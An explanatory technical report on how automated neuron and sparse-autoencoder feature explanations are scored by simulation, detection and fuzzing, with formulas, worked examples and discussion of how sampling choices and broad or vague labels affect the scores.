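# Simulation and Detection Scores for Automated Neuron Explanations, and What Happens When They Are Optimized

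## Neurons, dictionary features and the need to score their explanations

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, reads text on which a part of the network is active and writes a short description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where that part will be active on other text. The better the predictions, the higher the description's score. Researchers use models to write the descriptions because a modern network has far too many parts for people to examine, and they rely on the scores because people can check only a few of the descriptions.

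### From neurons to dictionary features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron is a single unit inside the model that produces one number, its activation, for each token. Most explanations describe only how the activation depends on the text, not how the neuron affects the model's output. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define the goal as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, so a good explanation lets a reader tell which inputs produce a high activation.

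Neurons are often hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

One proposed cause is superposition. A network has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each pattern with its own combination of neurons. This can work because most patterns are rare and seldom occur together. The drawback, which *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes as interference, is that when one pattern is present, the network also weakly represents others.

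Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to a mix of patterns. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case in which mixing helps the model even without superposition. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common patterns, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first pattern, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the rest. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the patterns, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, so training favors this neuron even though it is harder to describe.

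A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to pull the mixture apart. It takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ of activations at one point in the model and rebuilds it as a sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a dictionary feature, and the nonnegative number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation, or its strength on the current token. The SAE has more directions than $\mathbf{x}$ has entries, so it could reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ in many uninformative ways. Training rules out most of them by penalizing the sum of the $f_i$ along with the reconstruction error. This makes the activations sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero on any one token.

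One of the features that Bricken and colleagues found this way responds to Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. When they searched each neuron's twenty strongest examples for Arabic script, they found only one such example, from one neuron, so anyone studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed the pattern.

Dictionary features are clearer than neurons, but there are many more of them. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main analysis and 131,072 in their largest. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were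 "dead", meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves almost 12 million to describe. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen family of language models, has roughly 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, or about five million for that model alone.

Human labeling has covered far fewer neurons and features than this. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment above any metric, and one of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. They called the work "labor intensive". In the same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

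### The explain-and-score loop

Most later work follows the same procedure. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature is active. They then show the explainer some of the activating passages, usually with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of the feature. They give the scorer this description and new passages, some activating and some not, and compare the scorer's predictions with the recorded activations.

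*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with a feature that is active on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". The scorer then had to pick out the activating passages from a set that also included a list of frozen foods.

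The test is meaningful only if the explanation is the scorer's only information about the feature. The scorer must not be given the true activations of the passages it judges. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that the scoring passages must also differ from those given to the explainer. Otherwise, an explanation could score well by describing a handful of examples.

Versions of the loop differ mainly in the scorer's task. In OpenAI's 2023 method, the scorer predicts a number for every token, while for the later scores from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, it makes cheaper yes-or-no judgments. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At these prices a laboratory can label every feature it finds, and the score is often the only check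 on a label.

### Explanations as classifiers

Paulo and colleagues propose that an explanation should serve as a binary classifier that separates activating from non-activating passages. They argue this because features are sparse. A feature is at zero almost everywhere, so predicting its average active value wherever it fires, and zero elsewhere, would already capture most of its variation.

Seen this way, every passage falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) fits the explanation and activates the feature. A false positive (FP) fits the explanation but does not activate the feature, and a false negative (FN) activates the feature without fitting the explanation. A true negative (TN) does neither. The usual measures combine the four counts:

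- Recall is $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$, the share of real activations that the explanation covers.
- Precision is $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$, the share of the text covered by the explanation on which the feature is in fact active.
- F1 is $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is high only when both are.
- Balanced accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$, the average of the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on non-activating ones.

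The Pearson correlation does not need a yes-or-no answer. For real activations $x_i$ and predicted activations $y_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues use an imaginary neuron in an image model to show how far these measures can disagree. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so the correct explanation is "pet". They compare this explanation with three wrong ones on recall and precision. The other columns here apply the formulas above to the same six pictures.

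| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron. "Pet" also has perfect recall, so recall alone doesn't distinguish the two. Precision doesn't penalize explanations for being too narrow, so "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have perfect precision. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the prediction never varies. Bricken and colleagues assign a score of zero in such cases.

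"Pet" scores highest here on F1, balanced accuracy and correlation, but this example is an easy test for these metrics because half of the pictures activate the neuron. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical dictionary feature is active on less than 0.01% of passages.

The names of these measures vary between papers and are easy to confuse. This report treats the explanation as the prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth. Some researchers instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. Anthropic's papers use a third set of terms, in which "specificity" is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires (recall here) and "sensitivity" is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present (precision here). The 81% for the Arabic feature is therefore a recall.

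Recall is also much easier to measure than precision. Measuring recall requires only text on which the feature is active, which the researcher has already collected. Measuring precision requires a representative sample of text that fits the explanation, whether or not the feature fires on it. Templeton and colleagues reported more difficulty measuring precision, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias, and left this largely to future work.

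### Broad, narrow and vague explanations

A broad explanation covers more text than activates the feature, so its precision is low. "Animal" is too broad for the pets neuron, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that is active only on flying birds. An explainer that sees only activating examples can easily make this mistake, because the examples may all contain birds without showing that most other birds do not activate the neuron.

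A narrow explanation covers only part of the text that activates a neuron, so its recall is low. Polysemantic neurons are prone to such explanations. For a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, the explanation "Korean text" correctly describes one of these but misses most of the neuron's activity.

The best-known dictionary feature may have a narrow label. Templeton and colleagues named a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge because nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical reading notes, estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest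 activations have the most effect on the model's behavior, which makes the label more useful than that figure suggests. Both points can be right, because recall counts every activation equally while correlation gives large ones more weight. The same label can therefore score poorly on recall and respectably on correlation.

An explanation can be both too broad and too narrow. "Dog or bear" misses the cat and wrongly includes the bear, so its recall and precision are both 0.67. The label "Arabic script" has both faults in a milder form. About a fifth of the feature's active tokens are not Arabic, and the feature does not fire on some tokens that are, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different feature fires.

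An explanation can also be vague, meaning that it is worded so loosely that the scorer must guess where it applies. "Animal" is broad but clear, since any two readers would apply it to the same six pictures. If the label for the pets neuron were "creatures people feel close to", one scorer might accept the monkey and another reject it. Such a label has no precision or recall until a scorer settles on a reading, so its score depends partly on the scorer's habits. A generous reading makes it broad, and a strict one may make it narrow. The description of the "retreat" feature above becomes vaguer towards the end, since many verbs involve some "shift in position, state, or context".

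### When a score becomes a target

An error in a score does limited harm when the score is only used to evaluate a finished explanation. It misleads readers about that explanation but doesn't change the wording. The score becomes an optimization target once someone selects or trains something to raise it. In the simplest case, a researcher generates ten explanations for a feature and keeps the one that scores highest, so any quirk in the scoring influences the choice.

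Researchers intended from the start to optimize these scores. Most of OpenAI's first explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI reported several ways to raise the scores. In one, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revised it after seeing how the neuron responded to them. In another, the researchers changed the activation functions of the network under study, so the score guided the network's design as well as the wording of the explanations. OpenAI then invited others to find ways to produce "higher-scoring explanations". Paulo and colleagues likewise propose using scores as feedback for training explainers and tuning the pipeline, and suggest using a low average score to identify a poor SAE.

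Revising an explanation against counterexamples brings in new evidence about the neuron, so a higher score afterward may well mean a better explanation. But an explainer can also raise its score by broadening a description until it covers every activating example, or by making the wording vague enough for a lenient scorer to match it to the examples. If the score does not penalize the loss of precision enough, selection will favor those changes over accuracy, and stronger selection will favor them more. The question is whether simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, as researchers compute them in practice, reward broad or vague explanations over accurate ones, and what happens to the explanations when people, training procedures or AI agents push those scores up.

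## How simulation scoring works

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used it to score GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 what a neuron does, and William Saunders worked out the scoring. GPT-4 writes the explanations and also acts as the scorer, called the simulator. The simulator uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a new passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

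### What the explainer sees

According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the network and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it then showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single activations. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), instead gives 50,000 texts and the top twenty. Lee and colleagues worked with OpenAI's code, so their figures are probably right.

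GPT-4 receives the excerpts with one token per line, each followed by a tab and a whole number from 0 to 10. The number is the neuron's activation on that token, scaled so that the neuron's highest activation becomes 10 and anything at or below zero becomes 0.

The prompt starts with a few worked examples. In one, which uses fragments of film reviews, the neuron's activation is 2.83 on "disappearing", 4.24 on the last token of "reappearing", 4.12 on the last token of "escaping", and negative on most other tokens. The explanation supplied for this neuron is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". The five excerpts for the new neuron follow the examples, and GPT-4 completes the pattern by writing an explanation.

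Lee and colleagues point out that this layout takes four times as many tokens as the plain text and is hard for a person to follow. They instead gave the explainer the plain excerpt and a list of its most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the new prompt raised the average simulation score from 0.24 to 0.29 on neurons that OpenAI had found relatively easy to explain. Five of the researchers also rated explanations of such neurons without knowing which prompt produced them, and their average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, neither measure changed significantly.

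### Predicting an activation for each token

The simulator's prompt uses the same layout, except that each worked example gives the explanation before the activations. The instructions describe the task and add that most activations will be 0. The prompt then gives the explanation under test and a new passage without its activations.

OpenAI does not simply ask the simulator to write down a number. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Where an activation should come next, some of this probability goes to the numbers from 0 to 10. OpenAI keeps only those numbers, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and takes the average. If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ after token $t$, the prediction is

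$$\hat{a}_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

For example, if the simulator assigns a probability of 10% to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the prediction is the weighted average, 1.1. Averaging means the prediction reflects the simulator's uncertainty. A clear explanation tends to produce zeros and a few high predictions, while a vague one is more likely to produce middling predictions on many tokens.

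OpenAI wrote several versions of the simulator, which differ in how they get these probabilities.

The token-by-token version uses a separate prompt for each token. The prompt contains the passage up to and including that token, and the simulator predicts the activation on that token only. This is simple but slow, because a 64-token passage needs 64 prompts, each repeating the instructions and the worked examples.

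The all-at-once version gets all 64 predictions from one prompt, which contains the whole passage with "unknown" in place of every activation. In the worked examples, the activations start as "unknown" but switch to real numbers partway through, so at each token of the new passage, the simulator puts most of its probability on another "unknown" and a little on each number that could come next if the switch happened there. Rescaling turns those small probabilities into a prediction. The simulator doesn't have to generate any text, since OpenAI only needs the probabilities it assigns to text already in the prompt.

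In both versions, a prediction depends only on the current token and the ones before it. The same is true of the neuron's real activation, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right.

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, which is why Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator instead of GPT-4. OpenAI's code includes a scoring method for models without these probabilities, in which the simulator copies out the passage and writes its prediction after each token as a whole number. The simulator receives the entire passage before it starts, so its predictions can draw on later words that the neuron had no access to. If the copy does not match the original, the code replaces every prediction for that passage with zero, so a copying error can lower the score of a good explanation.

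### From predictions to a score

Suppose the explanation is "kinds of weather", and the scoring passage is the sentence "Heavy rain turned to snow overnight". The numbers here are invented. At "Heavy", an all-at-once simulator puts 90% of its probability on "unknown", 6% on 0, 2% on 2 and 2% on 3. Without "unknown", the last three become 60%, 20% and 20%, and the prediction is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. The other tokens work the same way:

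| | Heavy | rain | turned | to | snow | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The real activations have a mean of 1 and the predictions a mean of 3. Subtracting the means gives squared deviations that add up to 14 for the activations and 76 for the predictions, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 30. The score is

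$$r = \frac{30}{\sqrt{14 \times 76}} \approx 0.92$$

This is high even though the simulator gave "rain" and "snow" the same prediction and the neuron is twice as active on "rain".

OpenAI scores each explanation on several passages, computing one Pearson correlation over all their tokens rather than averaging the correlations of the separate passages. For example, a second passage might be "The committee will meet on Tuesday", where the neuron is inactive and the simulator correctly predicts zero for every token. This passage has no correlation of its own because neither the activations nor the predictions vary, but adding it to the pool raises the score slightly, to $39/\sqrt{17 \times 103} \approx 0.93$. The pooled score therefore gives an explanation credit for correctly predicting inactivity on unrelated text as well as activity on text about weather.

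The prediction for "rain" was 8, but the real activation was 4. Predictions are on a scale from 0 to 10, whatever the neuron's own range. An extra step, calibration, converts them to the neuron's units. Linear calibration replaces each prediction $\hat{a}$ with $\alpha + \beta\hat{a}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen to fit recorded activations. When fitted to the weather sentence, it turns both 8s into about 3.

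A linear calibration has no effect on the simulation score, because adding $\alpha$ shifts every prediction and the mean equally, and a positive $\beta$ multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same amount. Calibration strongly affects other measures, such as $R^2$, which OpenAI's code also calculates. $R^2$ compares the squared prediction errors with the variance of the real activations. For the weather sentence, $R^2$ is −2.9 before calibration and 0.85, the square of the correlation, after it.

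Calibration also matters for a more demanding test, which puts the predictions back into the network. Atkinson and Feucht call this ablation scoring and describe it as the paper's "gold standard". It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes, so the simulated values must be in the right units. Let $m(x)$ be the model's normal output on text $x$, $m(x, n{=}s(x))$ its output when neuron $n$ takes the simulated values, and $m(x, n{=}\mu)$ its output when the neuron always takes its mean value. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

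$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged here over the tokens. The score is 1 if the simulated neuron leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than a neuron fixed at its mean activation. Because this test takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues used it to check that the correlation was a reasonable substitute, then mostly relied on the correlation.

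### Top-and-random sampling

The correlation formula is fairly sound. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for comparing explanations with activations, and Pearson correlation was one of only five that passed both of their basic checks, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. But a correlation describes only the text it is computed on, and OpenAI had to compromise in choosing that text.

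A score on random text estimates how well the explanation works on text in general, but Atkinson and Feucht explain that neurons rarely activate on such text. If a neuron is active in one passage out of every thousand, a random sample needs about 5,000 passages to include five active ones. With 64 tokens per passage, the simulator would have to make 320,000 predictions for this neuron alone, or almost 100 billion for a network the size of GPT-2 XL if all its neurons were like this one. Nearly all of those predictions would be zeros for text on which the neuron is inactive.

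Finding active passages costs little by comparison, since OpenAI had already recorded the activations to choose examples for the explainer, and the main expense was running GPT-4. Top-and-random sampling therefore combines some of the neuron's most strongly activating passages, excluding those the explainer saw, with passages drawn at random. With five of each, the simulator makes 640 predictions per neuron, 500 times fewer than in the random sample above. The top passages ensure there is some activity to predict, and the random ones show whether the simulator also predicts activity where there is none.

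Besides cost, polysemantic neurons were a reason to score explanations on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts (top-and-random scoring). No short explanation can cover everything such a neuron responds to, but its strongest activations may come mainly from one pattern. Atkinson and Feucht therefore describe top-and-random scores as a way to test the method as if polysemanticity were already solved. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on random text, which were lower.

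This sampling method overrepresents strongly activating passages, which make up half of the ten in this example but a tiny fraction of ordinary text. It also misses most weak and moderate activations, because they are too low to be among the top passages and too rare to appear often in a few random ones. However, OpenAI published text from several activation levels for each neuron, so other researchers could score its explanations on a different mix.

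### The 2023 release

OpenAI released its explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, in 48 layers of 6,400 each. The vast majority of them scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 and note that scores fell further in later layers. Scores also fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger networks. More capable explainers did better, but OpenAI found that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people.

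Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues report that most of these neurons were in the early layers, and OpenAI called most of them "not very interesting". OpenAI also found many neurons that looked interesting but that GPT-4 had failed to explain well.

OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 as a sign that the explanation captures most of what the neuron does on its most strongly activating text, at least in GPT-4's simulation. A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions, after the best linear fit, account for 64% of the variance in the real activations on the scoring text. It does not mean that 80% of the predictions are right, or that precision or recall is 0.8.

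A simulation score clearly depends on the simulator and the set of passages as well as the explanation. Lee and colleagues took neurons whose published scores, with GPT-4 as the simulator, were above 0.35. They had GPT-4 explain these neurons again with OpenAI's original prompt, but used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. The average score was 0.23. Part of the drop is expected, because choosing neurons for their high scores also selects for good luck in the first round. The published explanations had also gone through a revision step that the new ones lacked.

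OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on other kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. The score also doesn't measure how the neuron affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. The explanation "periods" would score equally well in both cases.

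There was some evidence that the scores track what people value in an explanation. One worry was that GPT-4 might write explanations that another copy of GPT-4 could use but people couldn't understand. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked this with human judges, who preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

But the paper's list of contributions also credits Leo Gao with being the first to notice that explanations were "overly broad". Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's explanations, including those of the top 0.6% of neurons, and called the findings "inauspicious".

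### Simulation for dictionary features

Simulation scoring needs only an activation for each token, so it works for dictionary features as well as neurons. Researchers extended it to features within months. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites two papers from 2023 that used the method, *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models* by Cunningham and colleagues and *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken and colleagues. Paulo and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues followed a similar approach for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

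The procedure is almost the same for dictionary features, but they are much sparser than neurons, which affects what the score measures. If a feature is active on less than 0.01% of passages, as Paulo and colleagues estimate is typical, the chance that any of five random passages activates it is less than 1 in 2,000. The random passages then test only whether the simulator predicts no activation on unrelated text. Nearly all the information about where the feature is active comes from the passages the researcher picked for their activations.

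Sparsity also makes it more important how researchers handle a simulator that predicts zero everywhere, since the correlation is then undefined. OpenAI's code returns no score, while Bricken and colleagues assign a zero. OpenAI's approach is more lenient because leaving out the failures raises the average.

OpenAI's prompts are also still in use. Johnny Lin adapted the original explainer into *oai_token-act-pair* for Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, adding newer models and other context lengths. The site lists recent explanations made this way, including one in which GPT-4o describes a feature of the small open model Gemma 2B as "the beginning of a new text or document".

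*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* extends simulation to image models. Its simulator is SigLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture. Explanations from several earlier methods scored poorly on this test.

Some scores for dictionary features don't come from simulation, though their names can suggest that they do. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports "auto-interpretability scores" of about 72% to 80% for standard SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, another small open model. A language model reads the explanation and judges whether each sample of text would activate the feature, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. A high percentage is much easier to achieve than a high correlation. If half of the samples activate the feature and the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds, the score is 75%, but the correlation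 between its answers and the truth is only 0.5.

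## How detection and fuzzing scores work

A simulator must predict a number for every token, and for a dictionary feature nearly all of those numbers are zero. In July 2024, EleutherAI released two scores that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and judges which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Paulo and colleagues then tested both scores at scale and added others. Their code is now a library called delphi, and Neuronpedia runs a version of it.

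### The case for yes-or-no answers

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier on the grounds that whether a sparse feature is active accounts for most of the variance in its activation. Exactly how much depends on how widely the activation varies when the feature is active. Let $p$ be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of its active values divided by their mean. A perfect yes-or-no prediction then explains this share of the variance:

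$$r^2 = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\kappa^2}$$

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, derives the same formula for passages in which only the middle token is ever active. For a very sparse feature, $p$ is close to zero and the share is about $1/(1+\kappa^2)$. The share is 80% if the standard deviation of the active values is half their mean, 50% if the two are equal, and 20% if the standard deviation is twice the mean. The argument therefore works for features whose active values are fairly even, but sparsity alone is not enough.

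A better reason to ignore activation strength may be that explanations seldom mention it. For example, the explanation "kinds of weather" doesn't help a simulator predict whether the neuron activates more on "rain" than on "snow", so a score that ignores strength loses little information about the explanation.

EleutherAI also had practical reasons to prefer detection and fuzzing over simulation. Judging a passage is closer to what language models normally do than writing out activations, so smaller models can manage it. Short answers also cost less, which leaves money to test more passages, including ones that activate the feature only weakly. EleutherAI considered simulation biased toward recall and wanted scores that measure precision too.

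### Detection

To collect passages for scoring, Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of web text through each model and recorded where every feature was active. In the larger SAEs they used for Gemma 2 9B, which had 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never fired on this text, so they could not be scored.

For each remaining feature, they sort the activating passages, each 32 tokens long, by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw the same number from each. EleutherAI drew five per decile in 2024, for a total of 50, and Paulo and colleagues later drew ten, for a total of 100. Half of the sampled activating passages therefore come from the weaker half of the distribution, whereas top-and-random sampling includes few weak or moderate activations.

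The non-activating passages are random text on which the feature is inactive. EleutherAI used 20 of them, and Paulo and colleagues used 100. Random text rarely resembles the activating passages, so it is a weak test of an explanation's precision.

The scorer receives the explanation and five shuffled passages, with nothing marked, and returns a list of five ones and zeros. Each passage is equally likely to be an activating one whatever the other four are, so the scorer can't work out an answer by counting. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) writes the correct answer for a passage $c$ as

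$$y(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_t > 0 \text{ for at least one token } t \text{ in } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f_t$ is the feature's activation on token $t$. One weak activation anywhere in the passage is enough to make the correct answer "yes".

One worked example in the detection prompt shows how hard it is to apply a loosely worded explanation. The explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Of the five passages, one mentions a tight end, another a defensive end, and a third a tackle and a guard, while the other two have nothing to do with football. The sample answers accept the tight end passage and the tackle and guard passage but reject the defensive end passage. A strict reader would accept only the tight end passage, and a generous reader would accept all three football passages, so the answers fit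 neither reading. Under the instructions, the scorer must also answer 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled". This phrase makes sense in the fuzzing prompt, where it also appears, but detection passages have no labels.

### From answers to a score

EleutherAI uses balanced accuracy because its 2024 test set had more activating passages than non-activating ones. A scorer that answered "yes" to all 70 passages would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0) = 0.5$. A scorer that always answered "no" or guessed at random would also have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so 0.5 is chance level.

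Paulo and colleagues checked this baseline by giving the scorer random explanations. The median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing. Real explanations of features from one of the Gemma SAEs had median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Explanations of neurons in the same model had medians of only 0.59 and 0.62, even when Paulo and colleagues counted just the 32 most active neurons on each token.

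Other researchers report the area under the curve, or AUC. This requires a scorer that gives each passage a degree of confidence, such as the probability it assigns to answering "yes". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

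Here $s^+$ is the scorer's confidence for the activating passage and $s^-$ is its confidence for the non-activating one. Suppose three activating passages get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-activating ones get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The activating passage has the higher confidence in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. If the scorer answers "yes" whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, it classifies two of the three passages in each group correctly, so the balanced accuracy is 0.67.

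AUC depends only on how the scorer ranks the passages, so a scorer that outputs "yes" too readily is not penalized as long as it gives activating passages higher confidence than the others. If the scorer outputs only ones and zeros, passages with the same output are tied, and AUC equals balanced accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports both detection and fuzzing scores as AUC.

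### Detection in SAEBench

SAEBench, a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs, is probably the most prominent use of detection outside EleutherAI's own work. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used it on more than 200 SAEs. For each SAE, they took 1,000 features that were not dead and had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of each. A GPT-4o-mini judge then read the explanation and 14 new, unmarked passages. Two passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly, two were sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and ten were random. Chen reports that the passages are 21 tokens long and usually have the strongest activation in the middle.

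The final score is accuracy, the share of the 14 passages that the judge gets right. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same score to compare SAEs.

Since about ten of the 14 passages are non-activating, a judge that always answers "no" scores 0.71. A SAEBench score of 0.71 can therefore come from a useless explanation, while a balanced accuracy of 0.71 is well above chance. The table below shows how much the mix of passages in the three test sets affects the score of a hypothetical judge that says "yes" to 90% of activating passages and 30% of non-activating ones.

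| Activating / non-activating passages | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | F1 | Plain accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 (EleutherAI's 2024 set) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 100 / 100 (the later, equal set) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4 / 10 (SAEBench) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Papers call all of these numbers detection scores. For instance, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses plain accuracy and sets aside features that score 0.7 or less. How strict that cutoff is depends entirely on the mix of passages.

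Fourteen passages are also too few to score a single feature precisely, because each answer changes the score by about seven percentage points. SAEBench compares SAEs by their average score over 1,000 features, which is much steadier. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been hard to find statistically significant differences between types of SAE using automated interpretability scores.

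### Fuzzing

In detection, a scorer can classify a passage correctly without knowing which words activate the feature, for example by recognizing the passage's topic. Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can identify those words. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program faulty inputs to see what breaks.

In the 2024 version, EleutherAI drew seven activating passages from each decile. It put double angle brackets around the active tokens in five of them and around randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two, matching the average number of marked tokens per passage. This produced 50 correctly marked passages and 20 mismarked ones, all of which activate the feature somewhere. An explanation that gives only the general topic should help little here, because the topic is the same in both groups.

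The scorer again judges five passages at a time. The prompt defines a passage as correct only if every marked token is representative of the feature. In the football example, "tight end" is correctly marked. The passage with "defensive" and "to the" marked is incorrect because "to the" has nothing to do with football positions.

The scorer does not have to check whether any tokens are missing a mark. If an explanation fits ten tokens in a passage and the feature is active on only one, the scorer can accept the marking even though the other nine are unmarked. Only mismarked passages can therefore expose an explanation that covers too many tokens.

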